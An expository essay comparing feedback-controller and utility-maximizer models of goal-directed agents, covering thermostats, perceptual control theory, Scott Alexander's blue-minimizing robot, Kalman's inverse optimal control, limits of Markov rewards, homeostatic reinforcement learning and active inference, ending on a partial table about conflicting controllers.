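# Inferring an Agent's Goals: Feedback Controllers Compared with Utility Maximizers

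## Two models of an agent that pursues a goal

Goal inference is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to bring about from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal, a machine or a trained AI system, and people usually infer its goals using one of two models. In the engineer's model, the agent is a feedback controller, which senses some quantity, compares it with a reference value and acts to shrink the difference. In the economist's model, the agent is a utility maximizer, which scores possible outcomes and takes the action with the highest expected score. The choice of model matters because an observer can see an agent's actions and their effects but not its goal. Depending on the model, the observer looks either for a quantity that stays stable when it would be expected to change or for a pattern of choices that some ranking of outcomes would explain.

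### A thermostat's loop

The standard example of a feedback controller is a thermostat. Its sensor reads the room's temperature, p (for perception, the usual letter in psychology). Someone has turned the dial to a reference value, r, say 20°C. The device subtracts to get the error,

e = r − p

and heats in proportion to it:

u = k × e

The constant k is the gain, the amount of action per unit of error. Many household thermostats switch a heater on and off, which makes the temperature zigzag around the setting, but a proportional controller is easier to analyse.

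Everything else that acts on the temperature goes into one term, the disturbance d: the weather, an open window, a room full of guests. Let d stand for the temperature at which the room would settle with the heater off, and measure u in degrees of warming. Then

p = u + d

These equations hold at the same time. The temperature determines the heating while the heating determines the temperature, so one has to solve them together:

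p = (k × r + d) / (1 + k)

u = k × (r − d) / (1 + k)

Take a gain of 50. With d at 5°C the heater supplies 14.7 degrees and the room sits at 19.7. If the weather improves by seven degrees, the heater drops back to 7.8 and the room rises to 19.8. Of those seven degrees, almost 6.9 turn up in the heating, upside down, and about 0.14 in the room. The action mirrors the disturbance because any movement of the temperature creates an error, and the gain multiplies that error into a push the other way. The small error that remains is what keeps the heater running. (Engineers can get rid of it by letting the action build up for as long as any error lasts.)

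Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, writes the loop more generally, with a multiplier F for how strongly the action affects the controlled variable, the quantity that the controller keeps near its reference value. When the gain is high and the reference value is zero, the action is roughly −d/F, where d is the disturbance. This expression doesn't include the gain, and F is a property of the environment. So an observer who plots an agent's responses against the disturbances may get a very regular curve but learn mostly about the environment from it.

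William Powers, the control engineer who built a psychology on this loop, gave an extreme example of the problem. In a paper collected in *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989), he reanalysed an experiment in which rats got a shock unless they pressed a lever a set number of times within a set interval. His model assumed that a rat presses at a rate proportional to the probability of a shock, and that it occasionally gets shocked because its pressing is uneven. With two fitted constants, the model matched observed rates of about 5 to 71 presses a minute, with a typical error of one press a minute. The same constants worked about as well for a second rat that had to press only once per interval instead of eight times.

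Powers then varied the rat in his model. Changing its sensitivity to shocks by 1,400 percent changed its pressing rate by only 37 percent, so he concluded that the experiment was more informative about the apparatus than about the rat. He did find one clue about the rat. When he assumed that it sensed the rate of shocks instead of their probability, the typical error rose to 3.2 presses a minute. Powers had no record of how the pressing times varied and had to assume it, so this is more a demonstration than a finding. Still, it shows how the data could help identify what the rat was reacting to, even though they were of little use for estimating how strongly it reacted.

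Gain is limited in practice because actions take time to work. A controller that reacts strongly and quickly to an outdated reading will overshoot, correct, and then overshoot in the other direction. According to Marken, the higher the gain around the loop, the slower the response must be.

### Maximizing expected utility

A utility function U assigns a number to every outcome. For each action a that is open to it, a maximizer estimates how probable each outcome o is, weights the outcome's utility by that probability, adds up, and takes the action with the largest total:

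choose a to maximize Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Suppose a man has no thermostat and must choose one heater setting for the whole night before he goes to bed. He thinks there is a 60 percent chance of a cold night (d = 5°C) and a 40 percent chance of a mild one (d = 12°C). His utility is minus the square of the difference between the room's temperature and 20°C. Setting the heater to add 15 degrees, which is right for a cold night, has an expected utility of −19.6. Setting it to add 8 degrees, which is right for a mild night, has an expected utility of −29.4. His best choice is to add 12.2 degrees, which has an expected utility of about −11.8, although the room won't be at 20°C in either case.

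To choose a setting, he needed beliefs about the weather and about what each setting would do. The thermostat makes no forecast, although control theorists have long argued over whether a good controller must contain some model of its surroundings. It does need a sensor that keeps working through the night.

The utility model is convenient mainly because it separates wants from beliefs. The man can revise the forecast without changing his preferences about bedrooms. The model also handles gambles and the distant future without any additions, and a classic theorem guarantees that a suitable utility function exists for anyone whose preferences among gambles obey four consistency rules. A controller has no built-in way to handle gambles or the distant future. To make a thermostat choose between a certain 17 degrees and a coin flip between 12 and 22, an engineer would have to add some way of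 representing gambles and looking ahead, and there are several ways to do it.

"This agent maximizes utility" can be meant in a strong or a weak sense. In the strong sense, the agent has a utility function, works out the consequences of its options and picks the one that scores highest. Someone who learns the function in one setting can then predict what the agent will do in another, where it has different means available. In the weak sense, an observer can describe the agent's behaviour as if it worked this way. The weak claim is true of everything, even a stone lying still, because an observer can take any record of behaviour and assign utility 1 to what happened and 0 to every alternative. It predicts nothing, because the observer writes the function after the fact.

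Most practical inference falls between merely describing an agent's past choices and identifying what the agent computes. An analyst who considers only a few simple utility functions, and tests the one that fits best on new choices, is making a falsifiable claim even if she doesn't know what the agent computes.

### Three agents in one room

Herbert Simon's word "satisficer" means a chooser who settles for good enough, but people often use it for any agent that stops short of the maximum. This looser use blurs a distinction that three one-line systems make clear. In these systems, x is the quantity at stake and u is the effort.

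- **Maximizer:** make x as large as possible.
- **Satisficer:** spend the least effort that gets x to at least a threshold. (This is a lazy one. Satisficers in general care only about the threshold.)
- **Controller:** u = k × e, where e = r − x.

Each agent controls a machine that can warm or cool a room by up to 30 degrees. The maximizer tries to make the room as warm as possible. The satisficer's threshold and the controller's reference value are both 20°C, and the controller's gain is still 50.

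| Room with the machine off | Maximizer | Satisficer | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | warms by 30, room at 35 | warms by 15, room at 20 | warms by 14.7, room at 19.7 |
| 25°C | warms by 30, room at 55 | does nothing, room at 25 | cools by 4.9, room at 20.1 |
| −20°C | warms by 30, room at 10 | no setting meets the rule | warms by 30, room at 10 |

On the chilly day, the satisficer and the controller are nearly impossible to tell apart. They behave differently on the hot day, because 25 degrees meets the satisficer's requirement, while the controller corrects deviations in either direction. On the arctic day, the maximizer and the controller look identical. The satisficer's rule doesn't specify an action that day, since no action can bring the temperature to 20 degrees, whereas the controller keeps heating at full power even though it will miss its target. An observer who saw only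 one row of the table could easily misidentify the agent.

The maximizer in the table has a crude utility function. A utility function can instead peak at 20°C, as the sleeper's did, and a maximizer with that function and a good thermometer would behave much like the controller.

### From torpedoes to layers of control

The claim that a machine can have a purpose, in a sense that science can use, came out of work done during the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, says that this work led to the short essay they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, and that the essay was central to the founding of cybernetics, the postwar science of control in animals and machines.

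Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour guided by error, meaning the difference between an object's present state and the final state that an observer interprets as its purpose. This includes a torpedo that homes on its target but excludes a clock, which was designed for a purpose but doesn't move toward any final condition. A cat chasing a mouse uses prediction as well as feedback, because it runs toward where the mouse will be. Poorly damped feedback can be recognized by its growing oscillations. The essay compares a machine that swings ever wider around the light it is tracking with a patient with cerebellar damage, whose hand shakes more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth.

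A frog's strike at a fly is over before any signal from the fly could correct it. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classifies the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, in the same paragraph that says all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback. The paper also gives a broader definition of purpose, which it admits is loose, as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. Marken objects that looking goal-directed is not enough, using an example from William James. Iron filings move to a magnet much as Romeo moves to Juliet, but the filings stop at a card placed in front of the magnet, while Romeo finds a way over a wall. The objection is fair against the broad definition, but the narrow one, which requires feedback, already excludes the filings because no error steers them.

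Engineers who studied pilots and gunners had drawn the reference value of the feedback loop outside the person, as the target on the display. Powers kept the loop but drew the reference value inside the organism, where nobody else can read it, so observers have to infer it. His perceptual control theory holds that behaviour consists of layered feedback controllers that control the organism's own perceptions.

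His 1973 article in *Science* explains the layers with the example of a soldier standing at attention with one arm straight down. A sideways force of one kilogram ought to lift a passive arm to about 30 degrees, but the soldier's arm moves by one degree, so he is evidently controlling its position. (This is a small version of the test for the controlled variable, in which an observer disturbs a suspected quantity and sees whether the agent cancels the disturbance.) An officer then orders him to point at a passing helicopter. His arm still resists brief shoves, but over several seconds it drifts upward and sideways as the helicopter approaches. The arm controller does not resist this drift because a higher controller, which senses the angle between the pointing arm and the line of sight, is changing the arm controller's reference value. The higher controller exerts no force of its own and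 runs more slowly than the arm controller.

The levels can continue upward. He points to obey the order, and obeys it for some further reason. The observer moves up a level by asking why he does something, and down a level by asking how. Powers put a small set of inherited conditions for survival at the top. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2017), an essay on the book Powers published in the same year as the article, gives the more everyday example of a driver who keeps a steady distance from the car in front without thinking about it. On an icy road, a higher controller for accident risk increases the distance that the lower one maintains.

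Layered controllers can also conflict. If two higher controllers set different targets for the same quantity, moving it toward one target increases the other controller's error, and their efforts can cancel. *A perceptual control revolution?* (Mansell and Carey, 2015) gives the example of a child who wants both to stay near safety and to explore. Such an agent may waver between options it fully understands, as people often do. An agent with one utility function has no reason to waver in this way.

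Mansell and Carey advocate the theory, but the revolution in their title has not happened. The theory's own association, IAPCT, concedes in *Psychology* that circular causality "seems to have never caught on" in mainstream psychology and neuroscience. Parts of the theory spread more widely under other names. In the 1980s the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier brought control theory into the study of self-regulation, and *Active Inference in Psychology and Psychiatry* (2024) notes that they drew on Powers's work. The same review finds similarities between Powers's theory and active inference, a current theory that brains act to make their sensations match their predictions. A 2026 review of the book *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* also finds the book's account of action consistent with Powers's. A small research community still works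 directly on his theory. Its clinical work includes *The Perceptual Control Model of Psychopathology*, which explains psychological distress as a loss of control sustained by conflict, and its animal research includes a 2025 paper on honeybees that shares Powers's title, *Living Control Systems*.

Alexander finds the theory persuasive for muscles and posture, but less so for higher levels such as "principles" and "systems". Suppose Lenin controls for communism. If someone hides his pen and paper, he should promote communism by some other route. If he doesn't, a defender of the theory can answer that he was really controlling his social status. If the defender stops there, the theory has the same problem as the weak sense of utility maximization, because the observer names the goal only after seeing the behaviour. To avoid this, the defender needs a new experiment with a prediction made in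 advance. If Lenin is controlling his status, he should respond to a threat to it even when communism is doing fine.

### The robot that shoots at blue

The robot in Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) is a good test of both vocabularies. It rolls forward, sweeps its camera, fires a laser at any part of the image whose blue value passes a threshold, and rolls on. Anyone watching would call it a machine for ridding the world of blue things, but when shown a blue hologram, it shoots the hologram, to no effect, and ignores the grey projector. With a colour-inverting lens over its camera, it shoots yellow objects and doesn't try to remove the lens. If it had a human-level intellect in a side module that couldn't control the robot, the intellect would be appalled, but the shooting would continue.

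Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". One could change its supposed utility function to "minimize what looks blue to the present camera, holograms excepted", but he regards that as overfitting a curve. He is right in the strong sense, because the program doesn't score outcomes or compare options. One commenter adds that a robot that really minimized the blue it saw would find a mirror and burn out its own camera.

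Richard Kennaway, a defender of perceptual control theory, replied in the comments that the robot does have a goal. He argued that control theory explains goals without abolishing them, just as optics explains rainbows. In his account, the controlled variable is the number of blue objects, the reference value is zero, and the laser is the action that reduces the error. A hologram is a disturbance too strong for the robot to overcome. Alexander answered that no variable in the program represents the number of blue objects. The robot looked to him like a plain stimulus-response system that fires when it sees blue.

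Kennaway granted that the example is as close to stimulus and response as its inventor could make it, then turned to the thermostat. A thermostat on a workbench is also a stimulus-response device, a switch that closes when its sensor gets cold. It controls temperature only in a room with a heater. If someone holds a candle near the sensor in that room, the rest of the room cools down, which is hard to explain by treating the candle as a stimulus and the cooling as a response.

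The candle example also applies to the robot, and it counts partly against Kennaway's account. A thermostat controls the temperature at its sensor, whatever the temperature in the rest of the room. By the same reasoning, the robot's controlled variable should be blue in the camera image, not blue objects in the world. This correction explains the robot's behavior with the lens, which makes yellow things register as blue. The robot shoots them until they no longer register. With the hologram, the robot still simply fails to control its variable. Because the feedback loop runs through the robot's surroundings, an observer can't tell what the robot controls from its program alone or from its behavior in a single environment.

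Alexander and Kennaway still disagree partly about what the word "goal" means. For Alexander, a goal must hold in every context. A robot that truly aimed to kill terrorists would stop a hacker from reprogramming it, because reprogramming would leave more terrorists alive. A thermostat fails this test because anyone can turn its dial. But the two meanings also lead to different predictions. An agent with a goal in Kennaway's sense will cancel disturbances to one sensed quantity, as far as it can. An agent with a goal in Alexander's sense will search for new means and defend the goal itself, as a strong utility maximizer would. The robot does a weak version of the first and none of the second.

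A real utility function does not settle every such case either. Another commenter, Wei Dai, imagined a robot that behaves just like this one but does compute with a utility function, defined over a flat grid of cells with intrinsic colours. The world contains no such grid, so it is unclear what that robot wants.

In one version of the story, the Department of Homeland Security built the machine to fight terrorists who wear blue uniforms. The department knew what goal it wanted but failed to capture it in the code, while outside observers could infer a goal only from the shooting. The two models lead to different answers for each party. Observers need to know which model is better for detecting the goal of an agent they can watch and perhaps disturb. For someone about to build or train an agent, the question is which model is better for specifying the goal it should have.

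## Theorems: when a controller is also a maximizer

Feedback controllers and utility maximizers may be rival models, with some behaviour fitting only one of them, or equivalent descriptions that no experiment could tell apart. Engineers and mathematicians have been proving theorems on this question since the 1960s. The answer depends almost entirely on how freely the observer may choose the utility function.

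Deriving a controller from a maximizer is standard engineering. Let x be the deviation of some quantity from its reference value and u the action. If the system is linear and the agent wants to minimize squared deviation plus squared effort, the best policy is a proportional controller, u = −kx. If the agent can't measure x exactly, then by the separation principle the best agent consists of an estimator, which works out the likely state from noisy readings, and a controller, which acts on the estimate.

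According to Baltieri and Buckley (2018), in *The modularity of action and perception revisited*, the principle requires linear dynamics, Gaussian noise of known size, a quadratic cost, and an estimator that knows about every action the controller takes. They doubt that living things meet these conditions, since organisms and their surroundings are highly nonlinear. Where the conditions hold, the maximizer is a feedback controller, so it would be pointless to argue over which it "really" is.

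### Kalman's inverse problem

In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked the reverse question: which costs, if any, does a given controller minimize? He considered only quadratic costs and linear systems with constant coefficients, one control variable, a state that the controller can measure, and a fixed linear control rule. Within those limits, he proved that a stable controller is optimal for some cost if and only if its "return difference" has an absolute value of at least one at every frequency.

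To find the return difference, an engineer cuts the loop, feeds in a steady oscillation at the cut, and subtracts what comes back from what went in. A large value means the loop strongly opposes whatever enters it, which reduces the errors a worn component would cause. Kalman's condition is that the feedback must not magnify such errors at any frequency.

In one dimension the condition reduces to a line of algebra. Let the deviation change according to

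dx/dt = ax + bu

where a is the rate at which the deviation grows by itself (or fades, if a is negative) and b is the strength of the action. The agent follows u = −kx. The candidate cost is the total over time of

q x² + s u²

so q is the price of deviation and s, which must be positive, is the price of effort. A stabilizing gain k is optimal for this cost only if

q/s = k² − 2ak/b

and the right-hand side is not negative.

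Setting a = b = 1 roughly describes someone balancing a stick on a fingertip, where the stick falls faster the further it tips. Any gain k above 1 brings it back upright. With k = 3, the formula gives q/s = 9 − 6 = 3, so the agent acts as if it weighted squared deviation three times as heavily as squared effort. With k = 1.5, the stick also comes back upright, but q/s would have to be 2.25 − 3 = −0.75. This would reward the agent for being off balance, so no cost function of the ordinary form explains the rule.

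The totals show what is wrong with the weaker gain. Each row covers one run, from a deviation of 1 until the stick is upright.

| Gain | Total squared deviation | Total squared effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

A gain of 1.5 leads to more deviation and more effort than a gain of 2. The controller pushes so gently that the stick keeps falling against it, so it has to push for longer. Nobody trying to minimize a weighted sum of deviation and effort would choose this gain, whatever the weights. The controller is still a perfectly good feedback controller in the sense that it has a reference value and reaches it.

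Whether a controller passes, and what preferences it seems to have, depends on the environment as well as on the agent. A room, unlike a stick, settles by itself. If a = −1 and b = 1, the formula becomes k² + 2k, which is positive for every positive gain, so any thermostat that pushes in the right direction passes. The thermostat with a gain of 50 acts as if it weighted squared error 2,600 times as heavily as squared heating. The same rule with a gain of 1.5 that failed with the stick passes in the room, with a ratio of 5.25.

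Kalman's limit is still a problem for people who infer cost functions by computer. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) handles cases with no exact solution by searching for a cost function whose optimal gain is as close as possible to the observed one. For the stick-balancer with a gain of 1.5, the nearest available gain is 2, which the optimal rule approaches as the penalty on deviation falls to zero. An observer who accepted this result would conclude that the agent cares about almost nothing except saving effort, when in fact it is wasting some.

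### Buying a fit with a richer cost

The cost above has no term that multiplies x by u. Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, showed that if such a cross term is allowed, every linear feedback rule of this simple kind is optimal for some quadratic cost. If the cost may also include derivatives of the action, the result extends to controllers with their own memory and to ones that respond to outside signals in advance.

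One might suspect that the extra costs are all perverse, paying the agent for error in some disguised way. They aren't. Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*, proved that every stabilizing linear rule is optimal for a cost that is positive whenever the system is off target or the agent is acting. For the stick-balancer with a gain of 1.5, one such cost is

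(u + x)² + 0.25 x²

Since dx/dt = x + u here, the first term is the squared speed of the stick. An agent with this cost function dislikes being off balance and dislikes fast movement, but is indifferent to effort itself. A person carrying a full tray might well have the same preferences. So the failure at k = 1.5 refuted one hypothesis about what the agent dislikes, but it did not refute maximization.

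Under the new family of costs, every gain k that keeps the stick up is optimal for some choice of weights, namely 1 on squared speed and (k − 1)² on squared deviation. The gain of 3 now has two explanations, one in terms of effort and one in terms of speed. Kalman's family ruled out some of the gains that keep the stick up, but the new one, which the observer adopted to get a fit, rules out none of them.

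It is possible to give up everything. Zanon and Bemporad's second proof starts from the cost

(u + kx)²

which is zero whenever the agent does what its rule prescribes. No policy can beat zero, so the rule is optimal. This works even for a rule that drives the system away from its target. In one of their examples the deviation would shrink by a tenth at every step if left alone, but the rule pushes the wrong way and makes it grow by a tenth. The agent's cost stays at zero while the deviation runs off to infinity. (They give the example as a warning to engineers. A program that insists on a stable solution returns a different rule from the one it was supposed to match.)

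The same trick works far outside linear systems. Any policy is optimal under a reward function that assigns 1 to the action the policy prescribes in each situation and 0 to every other action. This is again utility maximization in the weak sense, because the reward function only restates the policy.

Such cost functions are still useful in engineering. Zanon and Bemporad wanted to add hard limits, such as a maximum force, to a linear controller that already worked well, using software that plans by minimizing a cost function. They needed a cost function that reproduced the old controller's behavior whenever no limit was in play. Infinitely many would do, so they picked the one that was easiest to handle numerically. That choice doesn't reveal the controller's original goal. But they also point out that a designer can choose among the matching cost functions according to how the system should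 behave when a limit binds, which is the only situation where those functions can lead to different behavior.

### Tasks that no reward function expresses

The results so far show that any policy has some reward function. Many people who work on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to collect reward, assume that any goal has one too. Their "reward hypothesis" is that maximizing the expected total of a single numerical signal captures "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this hypothesis for Markov rewards, the standard kind, which depend on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on earlier history.

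Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learner, Bob, using only a reward function. Alice may define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each kind of task, they found examples that no Markov reward can express.

In one example, Bob moves on a grid, and Alice wants him to keep going in the same direction, whichever it is. Four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. Alice needs a reward function under which exactly these four policies are optimal.

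No reward can make "always up" and "always left" optimal without also making it optimal to zigzag between them. If "always up" is optimal, going up is a best move in every cell it passes through, and the same holds for "always left." A Bob who zigzags between up and left therefore makes a best move every time, so he does as well as if he had gone straight. A smaller example has two states and two actions, and Alice wants Bob to use each action in exactly one state. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes it optimal to use the same action in both states.

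Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, 200 sets at a time. Under nearly every condition they tried, some sets were inexpressible, and more were when the acceptable policies differed widely from one another. A computer can efficiently check whether a given task is expressible in a given environment and, if it is, construct the reward. But Alice needs to know which environment Bob will be working in, because a task may be expressible in each of several environments separately and still have no single reward function that works in all of them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends the list of difficult cases to three broad classes: tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does.

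A feedback controller could walk in a straight line by storing its first heading as a reference value, sensing its current heading, and correcting the difference. But this relies on memory, and if the state that Alice's reward depends on also included Bob's first heading, she could penalize every departure from it. The result therefore doesn't favor feedback controllers. Abel and colleagues left out rewards that depend on history because the number of histories grows so fast that learning from them may be impractical, and they leave relaxing this assumption to future work.

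The theorem also matters much more to a designer than to an observer. If an observer sees Bob always walk up, a reward of 1 for going up fits perfectly. Alice, the designer, knows that always walking left would have been equally acceptable and that a zigzag would not, and no Markov reward can express this. The observer doesn't know it, at least not from a single walk.

### Reward as movement toward a set point

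Psychologists have long faced a problem like the empty utility function. Saying that animals seek reward is circular if reward is defined as whatever animals seek. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) avoids this circularity by defining reward in terms of the body's set points, which physiologists can study without first observing the animal's choices.

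Let H be the animal's internal state, a list of quantities such as glucose and temperature, and let H* be the list of set points. The drive D(H) measures how far apart they are. It is the m-th root of the summed deviations, each raised to the power n, which for m = n = 2 is ordinary straight-line distance. If an outcome such as a meal changes the internal state by K, its reward is the reduction in drive:

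r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Food is therefore more rewarding to a hungry animal than to a nearly full one, and a helping large enough to overshoot the set point can have negative value.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that a policy which maximizes the total of these rewards also minimizes the total deviation from the set point, provided that the animal discounts the future, so that a reward t steps away counts for only γ^t of its value, with γ below 1. In discrete steps the proof is short. The discounted rewards add up to

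D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start, which the animal can no longer change. To make the whole expression as large as possible, it has to make the discounted sum of later drives as small as possible.

Without discounting, γ = 1, the bracket drops out, and the total reward depends only on where the animal starts and finishes. Suppose it starts 10 units from its set point. It can go straight there, or first drift out to 20 units and then return. Undiscounted, both routes earn 10, because the loss on the way out cancels against the gain on the way back. With γ = 0.9, the direct route still earns 10, but the detour earns −10 + 0.9 × 20 = 8. Keramati and Gutkin take this as a reason for animals to discount, since an animal that didn't would have no reason to avoid a detour that might kill it.

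This is the closest thing in the literature to a translation between the two models, but it covers their goals and not their mechanisms. The thermostat's rule, u = k × e, responds to the current error. A policy that minimizes total deviation may act quite differently, and may even increase the error for a while. In the experiment Keramati and Gutkin use as an example, animals got a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after a distinctive cue. Their temperature dropped markedly on the first day, but the drop gradually vanished over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to start warming up at the cue, before there was any error to correct. A simulated agent that learned from drive reduction did the same, but a plain thermostat would not have.

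The dictionary also fails if the reward includes anything besides drive reduction. To model very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus to the reward for eating it. A simulated agent that starts hungry stops at the set point when it has only ordinary food, but settles above it when it has the tasty food. An observer who inferred the set point from the level the agent defends would get it wrong, even though the set point is written into the program. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* later applies the framework to eating over longer periods.

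A set point, like a utility function, can be assigned to a system without showing that the system has a goal. Some biologists argue that a body may have no set points, only "settling points", where opposing influences happen to balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that one can always write down an energy function whose lowest point is the settling point, and treat that as the set point. This is mathematically reasonable for the systems they have in mind, but it would also give a set point to a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which has no goal.

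### Goals as expected observations

Active inference is a third way to write down a goal. The agent has a probability distribution over the observations it expects to make, and this distribution also represents its preferences. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, use body temperature as an example. A reading of 35°C is improbable for a living human, so a person at that temperature is "surprised" in the technical sense and acts to end the surprise.

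The translation into the other two vocabularies takes one line. If the expected observations follow a bell curve centred on r with width σ, the surprise at observing o is

(o − r)² / 2σ² + constant

The centre of the curve is a reference value, and the whole expression is a quadratic cost that penalizes deviation more heavily when the curve is narrower. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* replaces costs with prior beliefs as a general programme, and Keramati and Gutkin propose that the drive in their model is the same as surprise. *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, a review of how brains control movement, likewise treats the set point and the predicted state as equivalent. *Translating Predictive Coding Into Perceptual Control* (2019), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, says that the idea of closing the gap between expectations and sensations is "clearly just perceptual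 control theory".

The active-inference agent that Murray-Smith and colleagues describe does more than a Powers controller, which has a single reference value and needs no forecast. The agent acts on beliefs about the future. It uses a model of its surroundings to predict the results of each action, then scores them by how desirable they are and how much it would learn from them. Its goal is a whole distribution, so it can tolerate wide variation in one quantity and very little in another. It can also close a gap between expectation and sensation by revising its beliefs as well as by acting. If a thermometer in a warm room suddenly reads 5°C, a simple controller turns the heating up, but an active-inference agent with a decent model of rooms and thermometers may conclude that the thermometer is broken.

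That flexibility makes active inference look much like a utility maximizer with uncertain beliefs. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020) compares it with a branch of reinforcement learning that also treats choosing an action as inference, and finds that the two differ mainly in how value enters the calculation. The theory gives an observer a new place to look for the agent's goal, in its expectations, but doesn't specify what those expectations are.

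### What is left for evidence

All the translations above hold for one agent in one fixed environment. If the environment changes, descriptions that were interchangeable start to make different predictions. The stick-balancer with a gain of 3 may be following a fixed rule, minimizing a penalty on deviation and effort with a weight ratio of 3, or minimizing a penalty on deviation and speed with a weight ratio of 4. If each description is literally true of a different agent, and all three agents have time to learn about a change in the environment, the formulas give the gain that each would then use.

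| System | Fixed rule | Cost on deviation and effort | Cost on deviation and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stick (a = 1, b = 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No tendency to fall (a = 0, b = 1) | 3 | 1.73 | 2 |
| Actions twice as strong (a = 1, b = 2) | 3 | 2.30 | 1.5 |

No amount of observation could distinguish the three in the first row, but a few good measurements would be enough in either of the other rows.

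Real agents are unlikely to fit either pattern so neatly. A controller may have a second loop that retunes its gain, so a change of gain doesn't prove that the agent is maximizing anything. A maximizer may fail to notice that the system has changed and keep its old gain, which makes it look like a fixed rule. It would be evidence for a utility function if weights fitted in the first row predicted the gain in the second and third before anyone had measured it. It would be evidence for a reference value if the agent kept defending the same level against disturbances it hadn't met before. A theorem can't settle whether people, animals and trained networks pass either test.

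## Theory of inference: what behaviour can and cannot reveal

A change in the environment can separate two accounts of an agent only if the accounts disagree about what the agent will do afterwards. Many changes that look informative fail this test. Consider four agents that each act on a quantity x with an effort u, where

x = u + d

and d is the disturbance. In all four cases an observer finds x at 18 when d is 0, and at 19 when d is 10. The agent absorbs nine tenths of the disturbance, so it evidently has some goal that concerns x.

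### Four agents and one record

The plain controller has a gain of 9 and a reference value of 20. Its action is u = 9 × (20 − x), which is 180 − 9x. Putting that into the equation above gives 10x = 180 + d, so x = 18 + d/10. The value of x is therefore 18 without the disturbance and 19 with it.

The pushed controller has the same gain but a reference value of 0. Something inside it also pushes x upward with a constant force of 180. Its action is 9 × (0 − x) + 180, which is again 180 − 9x.

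The divided agent contains two controllers, each with a gain of 4.5. One has a reference value of 10 and the other has a reference value of 30. Their actions add up to 4.5 × (10 − x) + 4.5 × (30 − x), which also equals 180 − 9x.

The maximizer chooses u to maximize −(9(x − 20)² + u²). It uses the relation x = u + d, so the optimal effort satisfies 9(u + d − 20) + u = 0, which gives u = 18 − 0.9d. The effort is 18 without the disturbance and 9 with it, so x is again 18 and 19, respectively.

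The record fits an agent that wants 20, one that wants 0, one that wants 10 and 30 at once, and one that wants 20 but dislikes effort. The observer never sees x at any of these levels. An observer who averaged the two readings would put the goal at 18.5, which is wrong for all four agents. Real devices also stray from their target levels. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, points out that Watt's centrifugal governor, which textbooks describe as holding a steam engine at constant speed, lets the speed vary a little with the load.

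Plotted against x, the effort forms a straight line that reaches zero at x = 20, and a disturbance of 20 would confirm that all four agents stop acting there. But the pushed controller stops there only because its upward push of 180 cancels a downward correction of 180.

Further disturbances would only add points to the same line. Suppose instead that the observer doubles the effect of action, so that x = 2u + d, and sets d to 0. The three controllers keep their rule, so x = 2 × (180 − 9x) and they settle at x = 18.95. The maximizer now minimizes 9(2u − 20)² + u², so it chooses u = 9.73, which gives x = 19.46.

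That half-unit difference separates the maximizer from the controllers but, as with the stick-balancer, it isn't conclusive. The maximizer's best rule is u = 9b × (20 − x), where b is the effect of a unit of action, so a controller that retuned its gain to 18 would also settle at 19.46. And a maximizer that chose its effort in advance, believing that b was still 1, would supply 18 units and raise x to 36.

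To tell the three controllers apart, the observer has to change the agent itself. Their actions are the same function of x, so as long as they can push as hard as they like, no change outside them will separate them, including doubling the effect of action. If the observer halved the agent's response to its sensor and changed nothing else, the plain controller would settle at 16.4 and the pushed controller at 32.7. The divided agent would also settle at 16.4 if both of its halves were equally affected. But if the observer could switch off only the half whose goal is 10, x would jump to 24.5.

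The choice of intervention therefore depends on the question. A disturbance shows whether the agent responds to x. The observer has to change the consequences of the agent's actions to find out whether it takes them into account, and has to change some part of the agent to find out how its rule is put together.

### Conflict between controllers

Limits on output give the observer another way to detect the divided agent. In his 1973 book, Powers described what happens when two controllers act on the same quantity with reference values far apart. Between those values, both controllers have errors so large that they push as hard as they can in opposite directions. The pushes cancel, and neither changes when the quantity does, so nothing resists a moderate disturbance. Once a disturbance brings the quantity close enough to one reference value, the controller with that value reduces its output,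 and the other controller pushes the quantity back. From outside, the pair looks like one controller with a "virtual" reference value in the middle and a dead zone around it.

To see this in the divided agent, suppose each of its controllers can push with a force of at most 30, and the plain controller has the same limit.

| Disturbance | Plain controller | Divided agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 13.6 |
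| 10 | 19 | 15.5 |
| 18 | 19.8 | 18 |
| 22 | 20.2 | 22 |
| 30 | 21 | 24.5 |

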